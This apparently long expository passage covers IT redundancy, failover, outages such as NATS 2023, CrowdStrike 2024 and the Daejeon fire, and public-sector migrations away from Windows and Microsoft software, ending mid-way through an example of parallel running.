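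The faster arrangements cost far more. The committee's plan for 2026 lists 212 billion won for 13 active-active systems, or about 16 billion each, and 94 billion won for 121 systems with only their data copied, or about 0.8 billion each, although the systems differ in size. Active-active sites also need spare capacity. If two equal sites each run at 60% capacity and one fails, the other would have to carry a load of 120% and may fail too, from the kind of overload that keeps restarted services down.

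### Copying the data

How well a standby can take over depends on the data it holds. Replication means continuously copying each change from the main database to another one, and engineers can do this in two ways.

In synchronous replication, the main database reports a change as saved only after a copy at another site has confirmed it. If the main site then burns down, no saved change is lost. Waiting for confirmation delays every change. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a copy 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds for the round trip. A task that needs 100 changes, one after another, takes at least a second longer. If the connection breaks, the main database has to stop accepting changes or carry on without an up-to-date copy.

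In asynchronous replication, the main database confirms each entry at once and sends it to the copy afterwards. If the main site fails, any entries it hasn't yet sent are lost. Suppose hospital staff save four entries a second and the copy is 30 seconds behind. When the copy takes over, 120 entries are missing, and any of them could be a drug order. The delay tends to grow when the system is busy, so the average delay is a poor guide to the possible loss.

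Placing the sites close together makes synchronous replication practical but exposes both to the same flood or power cut. South Korea's interior ministry told the task force that recovery time approaches zero when the standby is within 50 kilometres. The US guidance for hospitals describes a standby more than 50 miles (80 kilometres) away. Some operators pay for both a synchronous copy nearby and an asynchronous one far away.

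Replication also copies mistakes. If a program writes a wrong dose or an intruder deletes a patient list, the same change reaches the standby moments later. Organisations still need backups, which are older copies that later changes do not affect.

### How a majority vote prevents two leaders

Fencing keeps an old database leader from doing damage after a new one takes over. The database's copies also need a way to choose the new leader without ever electing two.

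The usual solution is to run an odd number of copies and require a majority. A copy becomes leader only if more than half of all the copies vote for it, and the total includes any that are down or unreachable. Each copy has one vote per round. Any two majorities share at least one copy, so two leaders cannot win the same round. The leader also needs a majority to store each change before confirming it to the user.

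Suppose a hospital keeps copies of its drug orders at three sites, A, B and C, with A as leader, and A loses its connection to the others. B and C have two of the three votes, so they can elect B as the new leader. A cannot confirm new orders, even if it has not yet detected that it lost the leadership, because a majority of the sites must store each one. Staff who can reach only A therefore cannot save orders, even though their machine is working.

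When a majority of copies must agree on which one is in charge, three copies can lose one and continue, and five can lose two. With two copies, a majority means both, so losing either one stops the service. Operators with two main sites therefore often place a small third machine elsewhere just to vote. The vote doesn't check whether the program's work is correct.

### The availability formula

Availability is the share of time that a system works:

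*availability* = *uptime* ÷ (*uptime* + *downtime*)

A site with 99% availability is down for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If two such sites fail independently of each other, the chance that both are down at a given moment is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If a service can run from either of two independent sites, and each site is down 1% of the time, the service is down for about 53 minutes a year. A third independent site would reduce this to about 32 seconds. Calculations like this make redundancy look very effective.

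If two sites are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 53 minutes. Suppose instead that a tenth of each site's failures strike both sites at once and last as long as the others. These shared failures alone take both sites down for 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time. Each site is also down separately for 0.009 of the time, and these separate failures overlap for 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time. The total is 0.001081 of the year, or about nine and a half hours, which is more than ten times the estimate for independent failures.

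Adding a third site would save only about 40 minutes of downtime a year if the shared failures hit it too. Keeping two sites and cutting the share of failures that hit both from a tenth to a twentieth would save more than four hours. An operator in this position should spend money on making the sites less alike before adding a third.

The calculation also assumes that failover always works. If it fails one time in ten, and staff cannot fix it before the main site is back, the service loses almost nine hours a year from these failures alone.

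The one-tenth share in this example is only an illustration. Operators can rarely measure the true share because common-cause failures are uncommon and each has a different cause. They can learn more by examining what the copies had in common when both failed.

### UK air traffic control, August 2023

At 8:32 on 28 August 2023, a program at NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The program works out which part of each route crosses UK airspace and passes that part to the controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure that followed.

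The program had to find the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It chose Deauville in France, whose code is DVL, because DVL appeared in the airline's original plan. In that plan, however, DVL stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The program could not resolve this contradiction and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep bad data from reaching the controllers.

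The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures and broken connections.

Staff then entered flight data by hand at seven terminals. They could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Controllers had four hours of stored data, but it became less accurate as flights changed. NATS restricted traffic from 11:00, eventually to 30 flights an hour.

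Restarting the program did not help because the Los Angeles plan was still at the front of the queue, and the messaging system sent it again each time the program reconnected. NATS engineers did not contact the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. Frequentis Comsoft then found the solution within about half an hour. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result.

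Different software in the backup might well have prevented the shutdown. NATS's design document included a rule for duplicate codes, but the supplier's programmers left it out of the software. A second team working from the same document could have included it. NATS answered that building, integrating and proving the safety of a second program is expensive. It uses diverse software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but knew of no air traffic operator that does so for flight plans.

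Setting the plan aside after it stopped the main system would have been a cheaper protection. NATS objected that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were at fault. Frequentis Comsoft worried about losing messages that later updates depend on, though it agreed in hindsight that the backup should not have received the same data. The panel still thought the design should have isolated the plan, and its view seems right. The program had handled more than 15 million plans without this problem, so a single bad plan was much more likely than many. NATS could have had the program set aside the first bad plan and shut down only if more followed.

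On 30 July 2025, NATS had a radar fault that lasted only 20 minutes because switching to a backup resolved it, according to the BBC's *Flight disruption after major UK air traffic outage* (2025). More than 150 flights had still been cancelled by that night. In air traffic control, even a 20-minute recovery can disrupt a day's travel.

### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

The update that disrupted US hospitals in July 2024 could disable a main server and its standby together if both ran Windows and CrowdStrike's Falcon. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of detection rule that was defined with 21 inputs, although Falcon's code supplied only 20. Tests did not reveal the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never tried to read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did require Falcon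 to read the last input, and Falcon tried to read past the end of the list, in memory it should not have accessed.

When this error occurs in an ordinary program, the operating system closes that program and everything else keeps running. But this part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault crashes all of Windows. Falcon also loads early in start-up to catch malicious software, so many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

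The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In that time it reached about 8.5 million devices, which Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put at less than 1% of all Windows machines. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that machines running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working. A hospital that ran Falcon at both its main and standby sites would therefore still have had a working standby if the standby ran Linux.

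CrowdStrike concluded that it should release its detection rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines. It also gave customers more control over when they receive the rules, so a hospital can now update its standby a day after its main site. The standby is then a day behind in recognising new attacks, but for most hospitals this is probably a smaller risk than losing both sites.

Microsoft has been working on the kernel problem. Its *What's next* describes a platform, released on 17 November 2026, that lets security products do more of their work outside the kernel. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in early 2027 while keeping Falcon's kernel protections, according to ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*. Specialists told CIO Dive that security companies have reasons to stay in the kernel, because code there can stop a malicious program before it does anything,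 while code outside may react too late and is easier for an attacker to disable.

### The Daejeon fire, September 2025

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs data centres for the government. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers at its Daejeon centre were moving lithium-ion batteries from a server room to the basement, to keep them away from the computers. One battery caught fire, and the fire destroyed the room. Staff shut down the rest of the centre early the next morning. All 709 government systems there stopped, though the fire directly destroyed only 96 of them.

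Spare machines inside the building were no help once the whole building was off, and few systems had a spare elsewhere. Only 4.3% had a standby server and 2.9% had replicated storage, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server. In March 2024, at least one government body asked the National Information Resources Service (NIRS) for a standby for a top-priority system. NIRS refused a month later because the government had not yet settled its policy on such standbys.

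The worst data loss was from G-Drive, where officials stored their work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that a source at the interior ministry blamed the lack of a backup on the drive's size and said the other 95 destroyed systems had backups. Size is a weak excuse, because commercial providers routinely back up far larger collections.

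Recovery was slow even with a backup, because staff had to restore data by hand and wait for new equipment. Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, reported that three days after the fire, officials expected the 96 systems to take up to a month. By 31 October, five weeks after the fire, all 40 top-priority systems were working, and Asia Business Daily put the total restored at 631 of 709. On 14 November, staff finished restoring the 693 systems that stayed in Daejeon. The other 16 moved to a centre in Daegu, and the last of them came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

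The government approved about 178 billion won in emergency funds for the recovery, less than the 212 billion won in the 2026 plan for just 13 active-active systems. An agency that considers only its own budget may therefore find it cheaper to recover from a fire than to pay for standby systems. But that budget excludes the losses of people who could not get a document or a delivery, which are the main argument for standby systems.

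### What failover drills show

Drills let an organisation measure its recovery time and compare it with its target, rather than rely on a guess in its continuity plan. South Korea's National Health Insurance Service reported that its standby takes an average of an hour and a half to start, well within the three hours it allows for a hot site.

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a public electricity company, runs the most demanding drill described to the National AI Strategy Committee. The company built a standby site after an earthquake and a typhoon, and aims to switch to it within four hours. To test this, it cuts the power to its head office without warning. A company representative said that realistic drills interrupt service, so they depend on the determination of the person in charge. The committee planned to require public bodies that have a standby to run at least one live drill a year.

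Drills are more informative when they closely resemble a real failure. A standby that runs for ten minutes at night may not handle Monday morning traffic. Running the service from the standby for a full working week is a better test. Switching back afterwards makes it better still, because staff have to return a week of new data to the main site without losing any.

Drills also tend to test failures that planners have already thought of. If NATS had cut the power to its main flight-plan system, the backup would probably have taken over, giving everyone false reassurance. To find the actual weakness, testers would have had to stop the main system with bad data and then give the backup the same data.

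People need to rehearse for failures as much as machines need to be tested for them. In 2023 some airports and airlines learned of the NATS failure from the news. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel recommended regular joint rehearsals of major incidents and noted that a report on a 2014 outage had already found a serious lack of joint planning.

### When the software itself has to go

A failover drill tests whether a service can continue without its main site, but a withdrawal requires it to continue without its software. The hospital's standby cannot reduce *R*, however quickly it starts, if it runs the program that mixes up doses, because minimum service includes showing the correct doses. It would help only if it still ran a version from before the fault and staff could trust its data.

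Redundancy makes it harder to stop a faulty program, such as one that gives wrong doses. If technicians switch off only the main copy, automatic failover starts the standby and the wrong doses continue. They have to turn off failover first, then stop every copy and keep the orchestrator from starting new ones. In a database that uses majority voting, stopping three of five copies prevents further changes, but the other two may still show old charts. Restoring a full backup weeks later could bring back the faulty program along with the data.

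Copies on other people's machines are harder to deal with. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file from distribution in 78 minutes, but by then millions of machines had it, and many needed repair one at a time. An owner could also use a central update channel to send an instruction to stop as quickly as a faulty update, but only machines that can still start and connect would receive it.

A substitute makes withdrawal easier if it differs from the original in the layer being withdrawn. Suppose a record program mixes up doses. A Linux standby running the same program would have survived the CrowdStrike update, but it would still mix up the doses. A different record program running on Windows with Falcon would get the doses right, but it could have crashed along with the original on 19 July. Similarly, two AI tools from different sellers can't substitute for each other if both depend on the model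 being withdrawn.

Keeping a second record program is expensive, because the hospital has to pay for the software, train staff to use it and keep its data current. The hospital also has to check the data that the second program receives from the first, or any wrong doses will be copied across. It can limit the cost by using the second program only for allergies and drug orders, which it can go without for only minutes, and having clerks handle billing on paper forms during an outage.

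## Replacing an operating system or another layer of the stack

An organisation can sometimes replace one layer of its software stack and keep the others. After the CrowdStrike outage, for example, a hospital could have moved its standby server from Windows to Linux and kept the same record program, provided the program ran on both. Whether a program runs on both depends on its interface with the operating system, meaning the requests the program can make and the results it gets back.

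### Why layers can be swapped

A record program requests files from the operating system instead of controlling the disk itself. The operating system opens each file and returns its contents. If another operating system accepts the same requests and returns the same results, the program can run there too.

Standards bodies publish some of these interfaces so that anyone can build to them. POSIX, which the engineering association IEEE first published in 1988, defines how programs do basic tasks such as opening files and starting other programs. Linux and Apple's macOS follow most of it. But POSIX is a standard for source code, the text that programmers write, and they still have to compile that text, or translate it into machine instructions, separately for each operating system. A hospital can't recompile its software if the supplier went bankrupt without handing over the source code.

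The Linux kernel developers' best-known rule also protects existing programs. It says that a new version of the kernel must not break a program that worked on the old one. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, counts any such break as a fault in the kernel, even if the program relied on a bug in the old version. A hospital can therefore usually update the kernel under a twenty-year-old program without changing the program. The rule does not cover the shared libraries that many programs also need. Other teams maintain those, and some are less strict about compatibility.

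If a program exists only for Windows, a compatibility layer can translate its requests. Wine, the best-known one, runs Windows programs on Linux. When a program tries to open a file on drive C, Wine finds the matching folder on the Linux machine, makes the equivalent Linux request and returns the result in the form Windows would have used. Wine's developers have to reproduce thousands of Windows functions, including some that Microsoft never documented, so one program may run perfectly while another fails to start. Microsoft had similar trouble running Linux programs on Windows. In 2016 it released a layer that translated Linux requests for Windows, and in 2019 it announced a second version that ran a real Linux kernel instead.

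That second version uses a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. An office can likewise install Windows in a virtual machine on a Linux PC and run its old program there. This is more reliable than translation because the program runs on real Windows, but the office still has to license and update Windows. A container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs, is lighter because it shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. Containers therefore make it easier to move a program between versions of Linux, but they can't move a Windows program to Linux.

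An emulator translates the instructions of one kind of processor into those of another, so it can run programs written for hardware that nobody makes any more. Hercules, a free emulator, imitates an IBM mainframe on an ordinary PC. A tax office could use it to keep running old software after the original machine wore out, although it would need a licence to run IBM's operating system on the emulator. The software would be no easier to understand or change.

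### What defeats a swap

A published interface describes only part of what a system does. Hyrum's law, named after the Google software engineer Hyrum Wright, says that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its makers promised. Suppose a hospital's database has always returned test results newest first, although its makers never promised any order, and a ward program shows the first result as the latest. The hospital then installs a database that returns the oldest first. Each result is still correct, but the program now shows the oldest one as the latest, and a doctor may treat a patient based on last year's potassium level.

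Engineers have to test each program with realistic data to find such a dependency, because the manual doesn't describe it. Documented differences also cause trouble. Oracle's database treats an empty piece of text as a missing value, while the PostgreSQL database distinguishes the two. After a hospital moves from Oracle to PostgreSQL, a search for patients with missing allergy information may leave out those whose allergy field contains empty text.

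Some existing programs became unstable when France's education ministry tried to adapt them to work without Oracle, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), the report of a French parliamentary inquiry. The ministry thinks it cannot replace Oracle within three years, partly because the same small teams also have to keep changing the programs to carry out urgent reforms.

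An office that switches software may still need to exchange documents with offices that have not. Microsoft Office and LibreOffice, a free alternative, can open each other's files but lay out some of them differently. Many spreadsheets contain macros, small programs that automate a task, and LibreOffice can run only some of those written for Excel. French ministries that use both suites have trouble with macros, badly displayed documents and incompatible calendars, according to Clubic's *Ils vivent sans Microsoft depuis 20 ans, eux*, an article on an October 2026 report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court.

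Operating systems control printers, scanners and card readers through programs called device drivers, which some manufacturers write only for Windows. Wine is little help with these, because it translates the requests of ordinary programs, whereas many drivers run inside the kernel. The Linux developers' rule against breaking programs does not cover drivers. The developers freely change the interfaces that drivers use, so a manufacturer that keeps its driver separate from the kernel's own code has to keep updating it.

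An identity system is harder to replace because almost everything else uses it. Microsoft's Active Directory lists an organisation's users and computers and what each is allowed to do. Programs and shared folders check it whenever somebody logs in. The CEA, France's atomic energy commission, told the inquiry that it uses Microsoft's software to manage its identities, PCs and servers, and that it will not be able to replace all of its commercial software. Free identity systems exist, but to switch to one, technicians have to reconnect every program that checks logins, and a mistake can lock everyone out.

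If a hospital builds its appointment reminders on a cloud service that only one supplier offers, it has to rewrite them before it can switch suppliers. Switching is much easier when several suppliers offer the same interface. Many storage products, including MinIO, accept the same requests as Amazon's S3. DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, used MinIO in its file-sharing tool. When MinIO's maker tightened its licence in early 2026, DINUM began replacing the software, according to Clubic's *Tchap, Visio, Docs*.

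Even tools that make programs portable can be hard to replace. The education ministry runs its virtual machines on VMware, an American product. It told the inquiry that VMware serves as a complete private cloud and needs only a fraction of the staff that alternatives would. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the ministry said it had a plan to leave VMware, but that doing so would be much more complicated than leaving its databases.

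### An office with one old Windows program

Suppose a hospital billing office with 40 PCs wants to move from Windows to Linux. Six of its staff use a program from 2004 that calculates prices under old insurance contracts. The program runs only on Windows, and the company that made it no longer exists.

| Layer | Replacement | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Same browser, Linux version | Nothing |
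| Email | Thunderbird, a free program | Shared calendars |
| Letters | LibreOffice | Layout of old templates |
| Spreadsheets | LibreOffice | A few macros |
| Office printers | Linux drivers | Nothing |
| Invoice printer | None | Windows-only driver |
| Logins | Active Directory, for now | Other departments use it too |
| Pricing program | None | Windows only, no source code |
| Operating system | Linux | Pricing program and invoice printer |

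The office can change its email program and office suite while the PCs still run Windows. Staff then have less to learn at once, and they can go back to the old programs if something goes wrong. Once they have rewritten the macros, 34 of the PCs can move to Linux.

For the other six staff, technicians first try the pricing program in Wine. It starts, but crashes when it prints, so they install it on one Windows server, connect the invoice printer there, and let the staff open the program in a window on their Linux PCs. The office now depends on Windows for one task instead of all of them. If another faulty update crashes the server, the office can write those invoices by hand. Billing can wait for weeks, so there is time to repair the server.

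One program can lock a whole office into Microsoft software. Suppose the office pays €150 per person a year for Microsoft licences, or €6,000 in total, and a new pricing program would cost €90,000, which is 15 years of savings. If the managers think they have to replace everything at once, they will stay with Microsoft because of a program that six people use. If the office uses the shared server instead for, say, €2,000 a year, it still saves €4,000 a year and recovers a €12,000 bill for training and conversion in three years.

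The longer an office waits to replace its software, the more the switch tends to cost, because staff keep writing macros and technicians keep connecting programs to Active Directory. The cost also depends on what other organizations use. If every insurer sends Excel files with macros, the first office to switch pays for all the conversion work. A supplier that knows this can charge more before its customers find it worthwhile to switch.

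### The French Gendarmerie

The Gendarmerie, a French police force with military status, followed much the same order on a far larger scale. In the early 2000s it decided to move to free software, whose source code anyone may use and change. It first replaced Microsoft Office with OpenOffice, the forerunner of LibreOffice, on all its workstations. From 2008 it replaced Windows with GendBuntu, its own version of Linux. It closed its last accounts on Outlook, Microsoft's email program, in 2024, about 20 years after it started.

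The technology news site daily.dev reports that the Gendarmerie has more than 103,000 Linux workstations, while Clubic, relying on the audit court, reports 72,000 Linux laptops. The higher figure may include desktop PCs. About 2,500 machines still run Windows and Microsoft Office. The Gendarmerie needs some of them to exchange budget files with other ministries and others to run Windows-only programs, including software for number plates and video surveillance.

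The savings are also uncertain. The source of the 103,000 figure also claims that the Gendarmerie cut the total cost of its computers by 40% and saves €2 million a year. The audit court found that the interior ministry, which includes the Gendarmerie, spends €20 per workstation a year on office and collaboration software, compared with an average of €87 across the state. The court treats the €20 figure with caution, and the figure excludes the cost of Windows.

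This is strong evidence that a large public service can replace its desktop operating system, because police officers have relied on the new one for years. It is weaker evidence that others could do so cheaply, because the Gendarmerie has its own engineers to choose and configure the software and can order every unit to use it. It too has kept Windows for tasks that it could not easily move, including some police work.

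### Munich's return to Windows

Munich's city council voted in 2003 to move the city's PCs to Linux. The project, called LiMux, ended in 2013 with nearly 15,000 PCs on Linux, more than the city had planned. Munich put the cost at about €23 million and estimated that a comparable upgrade of its Microsoft software would have cost €34 million. Hewlett-Packard, in a study for Microsoft, estimated about €60 million for LiMux and €17 million for staying with Microsoft. The city disputed the study's assumptions.

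Under a new mayor, the council voted in 2017 to return to Windows, at a cost of about €50 million for the new desktop system. Staff had complained about programs that worked badly and outside documents that did not display properly. Consultants working for the city blamed many of the problems on how it organised its IT departments. In 2020 a new council coalition agreed to prefer free software again where possible.

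The reversal shows that a finished migration can fail for political reasons, even after a decade of work. The city ran on Linux for years, so the reversal does not show that Linux could not do the job. France's culture ministry had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It moved to free office software in the 2000s, but the minister's staff kept Microsoft Office, and trouble exchanging files with them helped bring the whole ministry back to Microsoft Office by the end of the 2010s. The ministry now spends €378 per workstation a year, the most of any French ministry.

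In both places, some people kept using Microsoft software, and those who had switched still had to exchange files with them. A migration is more likely to last if senior officials switch too, because they then have a reason to get the problems fixed.

### Schleswig-Holstein

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft software on about 30,000 workstations. Its government approved the move in 2024 and began with email and office programs. In October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to free software. By the end of that year, nearly 80% of workstations outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. Many of the others depended on specialist programs that work only with Microsoft Office.

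The state has completed its email migration and most of its office software migration, but it is replacing Windows more slowly. *Les Pays-Bas rejoignent le mouvement de l'UE de migration progressive*, a French article on European migrations, quotes a September 2026 post by the email company Tuta saying that the State Chancellery in Kiel has switched to Linux.

The state will save more than €15 million on licences in 2026 against a one-off investment of €9 million, according to N1's *Francuska napušta Windows na milijunima računala. I nisu jedini*. At that rate, the investment would pay for itself in a little over seven months. The full cost is probably higher, because staff spent time learning the new programs and technicians spent years preparing the move. Even if the cost were three times as high, the state would recover it in less than two years.

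### What France ordered in 2026

DINUM's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a press release of 8 April, announces that DINUM will replace Windows with Linux on its own workstations. It also requires each ministry, including the public bodies under it, to draw up a plan by autumn for reducing its dependence on suppliers outside Europe. The plans must cover workstations, collaboration tools, antivirus software, AI, databases, virtualisation and network equipment. The press release does not order any ministry to replace Windows.

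Many news reports went further. The Next Web's headline, *France orders all government ministries to ditch Windows for Linux*, reported an order that DINUM had not given, and IBTimes UK's *France Orders 2.5 Million Civil Servants To Ditch Microsoft Windows For Linux* put the number of workstations at up to 2.5 million. That number may come from a separate order of January 2026, which, according to The Next Web, requires 2.5 million civil servants to use Visio, the state's own video meeting tool, by 2027. The audit court counted only about 860,000 workstations in the ministries and their local offices.

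DINUM's own move to Linux covers only 200 to 250 machines according to KultureGeek's *L'État français abandonne Windows pour passer sur Linux*, or about 350 according to IBTimes UK. The directorate's Linux system, Sécurix, builds on NixOS, an existing version of Linux (yinqi, 2026, *Souveraineté numérique*). NixOS sets up each machine from a written description, so technicians can build many identical machines and return to an earlier set-up if a change goes wrong.

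The press release also says that 80,000 employees of the national health insurance fund are moving to the state's tools for messages, meetings and large files, but it does not say that they are leaving Windows.

#### The ministries' autumn plans

No ministry appears to have published its plan by early December 2026. LeMagIT's *Souveraineté numérique* noted in April that the consequences of missing the deadline were unclear. The best evidence of the ministries' intentions is the audit court's report of 22 October. According to Alliancy's *La Cour des comptes pousse les ministères vers le libre*, most ministries expect to keep Microsoft Office and move to Bleu once it meets the state's security standard for cloud services. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, will run Microsoft's online services in French data centres.

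Moving to Bleu would change who hosts the software but keep the software itself. *La Cour des comptes veut accélérer la sortie de Microsoft* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that the audit court objected that ministries would still depend on a supplier subject to US law. The court wants ministries to start moving to free software in 2027 and finish within three to four years.

The education ministry has meanwhile extended its Microsoft contract to 2029, for up to €152 million before tax, according to Clubic's *L'Éducation nationale piétine la souveraineté et signe à nouveau avec Microsoft*. The contract covers nearly a million workstations and servers, including those in universities. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, argues that each renewal makes a later move away from Microsoft harder to organise.

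The government is preparing to put more pressure on state services. On 1 January 2027, a new authority called Ariane will replace DINUM. SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM et pourra imposer ses outils* (2026) explains that, under a decree of 26 November 2026, Ariane's director will be able to list shared digital tools that state services must use. A ministry can get a temporary exemption if a shared tool does not meet its needs for security, confidentiality or availability. The list did not yet exist in late November.

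The state also has no complete substitute to put on that list. Its own collection of tools, La Suite, lacks a full spreadsheet, calendar or presentation program, and ministries treat it as an addition to Microsoft Office. In September 2026 the government signed a pact with French software companies, and one of the first working groups will deal with office suites, according to DINUM's *Pacte Numérique et IA*. In the meantime, ministries could use LibreOffice for spreadsheets and presentations, as the tax administration already does.

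### Pilots in Switzerland, the Netherlands and Denmark

Switzerland decided in 2026 to run a pilot on 3,000 of some 54,000 workstations. A pilot of that size can reveal many of the macros, printers and specialist programs that would delay a full move, but it does not commit the government to going further.

The Dutch government is developing DAWO, a working environment also based on NixOS, to replace both Windows and Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office service. Several municipalities are running small pilots, and the developers hope for a wider rollout from 2027. The project became more urgent after the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague in 2025 and the court's chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft has said it did not cut off the court itself.

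Denmark's experience is a reason not to count such plans as results. Its digital ministry announced in 2025 that all its staff would stop using Microsoft Office by that autumn. Six months later, the pilot still had 38 people, according to Danish trade press cited in elegartech's *Danemark*.

### The case for staying

There are practical arguments against replacing an operating system. France's social ministries told the inquiry that leaving Windows was unrealistic for now, because no ready-made alternative could guarantee that services would keep running and staff would stay productive. Windows is integrated with their specialist programs, security and logins, and they would have to replace it with a shrinking workforce. The foreign ministry's first technical tests of a move away from Microsoft were encouraging, but it expected many users to reject the change. It ruled out leaving Microsoft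 entirely because some services have to keep running and some staff need Microsoft's accessibility software.

In surveys, 87% of tax administration staff and 72% of interior ministry respondents said they were satisfied with LibreOffice. The audit court found that satisfaction depended more on habits, training and support than on whether the software was free. The French town of Échirolles, which began its own migration in 2021, likewise concluded that skills and ways of working mattered as much as the tools, according to DINUM's *La Fabrique du Libre #8*. These results concern office programs, so they do not address the social ministries' worry about specialist software.

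The audit court's upper estimate is that ministries could save €130 million a year by using a free online suite. It expects the suite to cost about €100 per workstation a year, compared with €250 for Microsoft 365, a difference of €129 million across 860,000 workstations. But the state spent only about €100 million on all its office and collaboration software in 2025, so most of the estimated saving is a future increase in spending that ministries would avoid. They would save it only if they would otherwise buy Microsoft 365. The court estimates that wider use of free programs installed on PCs would save less, €30 million to €65 million a year. Ministries would have to subtract the cost of moving, including adapting their specialist programs, from either figure.

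The objections are strongest for the systems underneath the desktop. France's tax administration still calculates taxes and exchanges data with banks on IBM mainframes, using programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. The mainframes cost €4.5 million in 2025 and work reliably. Rewriting the programs would be slow and require careful testing, and a mistake could affect millions of tax bills. Keeping the mainframes for now may well be sensible.

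But since 2010 the tax administration has given priority to free software in every new project, including the part of its income tax system that collects earnings data from employers. It also pays specialist French companies to support the free software it uses. This has reduced its use of Oracle without a large one-off migration. Similarly, the education ministry's new program for managing the country's 42,000 state primary and nursery schools replaces one built on Oracle and IBM software. The national pension fund plans to leave its IBM platform by 2031.

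Chatelain concludes that alternatives exist for the main American products but that moving to them takes several years. This seems right, so whether replacement is feasible depends on how much warning a ministry gets. If it can keep using Windows safely while it moves, a four-year migration is slow but feasible. If the supplier cuts it off, PCs with Windows installed would probably keep working for a while without security updates, but staff using Microsoft 365 could lose their email and shared documents the same day. A ministry that needs email to coordinate an emergency would then have hours to restore minimum service, so it would need a second email system already running.

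## Migrating a critical system while it stays in use

An organisation with four years to leave a supplier can keep its old system running until the new one is ready, but people will keep changing the data in the meantime. Because a bank can't ask five million customers to stop spending for a month while their accounts are copied, its engineers copy most of the data in advance, keep the copy up to date, and switch over once the records in the two systems match.

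### Finding the dependencies

Engineers start by listing every program, office and outside company that sends data to the old system or reads from it. Manuals are rarely complete, so the engineers also record which programs connect to the system. They need more than a month of records, because a list made in October will miss a program that prints tax statements each April. That program will then fail long after everyone thought the migration was over.

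Even a technology company may lack such a list. Amazon had more than 5,000 databases on Oracle software and no central record of who owned them or what depended on them, according to an Amazon case study on the website IoT ONE. In Amazon's data warehouse, a store of business data for analysis, 1,700 teams supplied data and 3,000 used it, according to OpsCompass' *Lessons Learned When Amazon Unloaded its Non-Bundled Oracle Databases*. Amazon barred new uses of the old warehouse six months before cutover, which kept the list from growing.

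The engineers then decide where each piece of data belongs in the new system. Suppose an old hospital program records an unknown date of birth as 1 January 1900. Unless somebody notices, the new program will treat these patients as more than 120 years old and may suggest the wrong doses.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, sets out the usual steps in migrating data in its *Final Notice* (2022) to the British bank TSB. Engineers match the old data to the new structure and remove duplicates. They write scripts to extract, convert and load the data, and then rehearse the migration with dummy accounts and a few real ones.

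### Copying data that keeps changing

Copying a large database can take hours or days. Engineers note a starting point in the database's log of changes, copy the data as it stood at that point, and then apply every later change from the log to the copy.

Suppose a database holds 20 terabytes and engineers can copy 500 megabytes a second. The copy takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. If users make 100 changes a second, 4 million changes are waiting at the end. The new database can apply 500 changes a second while 100 more arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 400 a second and is gone after 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. In general,

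*catch-up time* = *copying time* × *arrival rate* ÷ (*applying rate* − *arrival rate*)

If the new database could apply only 100 changes a second, it would never catch up with the old one. Once it has caught up, it stays a few seconds behind, and users can keep working on the old database until the final switch. One migration that AWS describes took six months, but the service was down for only an hour.

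The next step is reconciliation, or checking that the two sets of data agree. The simplest check is to count the records. Amazon's catalogue team did this after moving about 150 terabytes from 24 Oracle databases in less than two months, according to AWS. A count reveals missing records, but not a price attached to the wrong product. To find errors like that, engineers compare totals, such as the sum of all account balances, or compare the records field by field.

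### Running both systems on the same payments

The new system may process data wrongly even when the data is correct. In parallel running, both systems receive the same work and staff compare the results. Only one system must act on the results, or a bank, for example, would send every payment twice. The old system usually keeps sending the money while the new one writes its payments to a file for comparison.

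Suppose a bank does this for one day and gets the following results:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total value | £2,450,000 | £2,450,180 |

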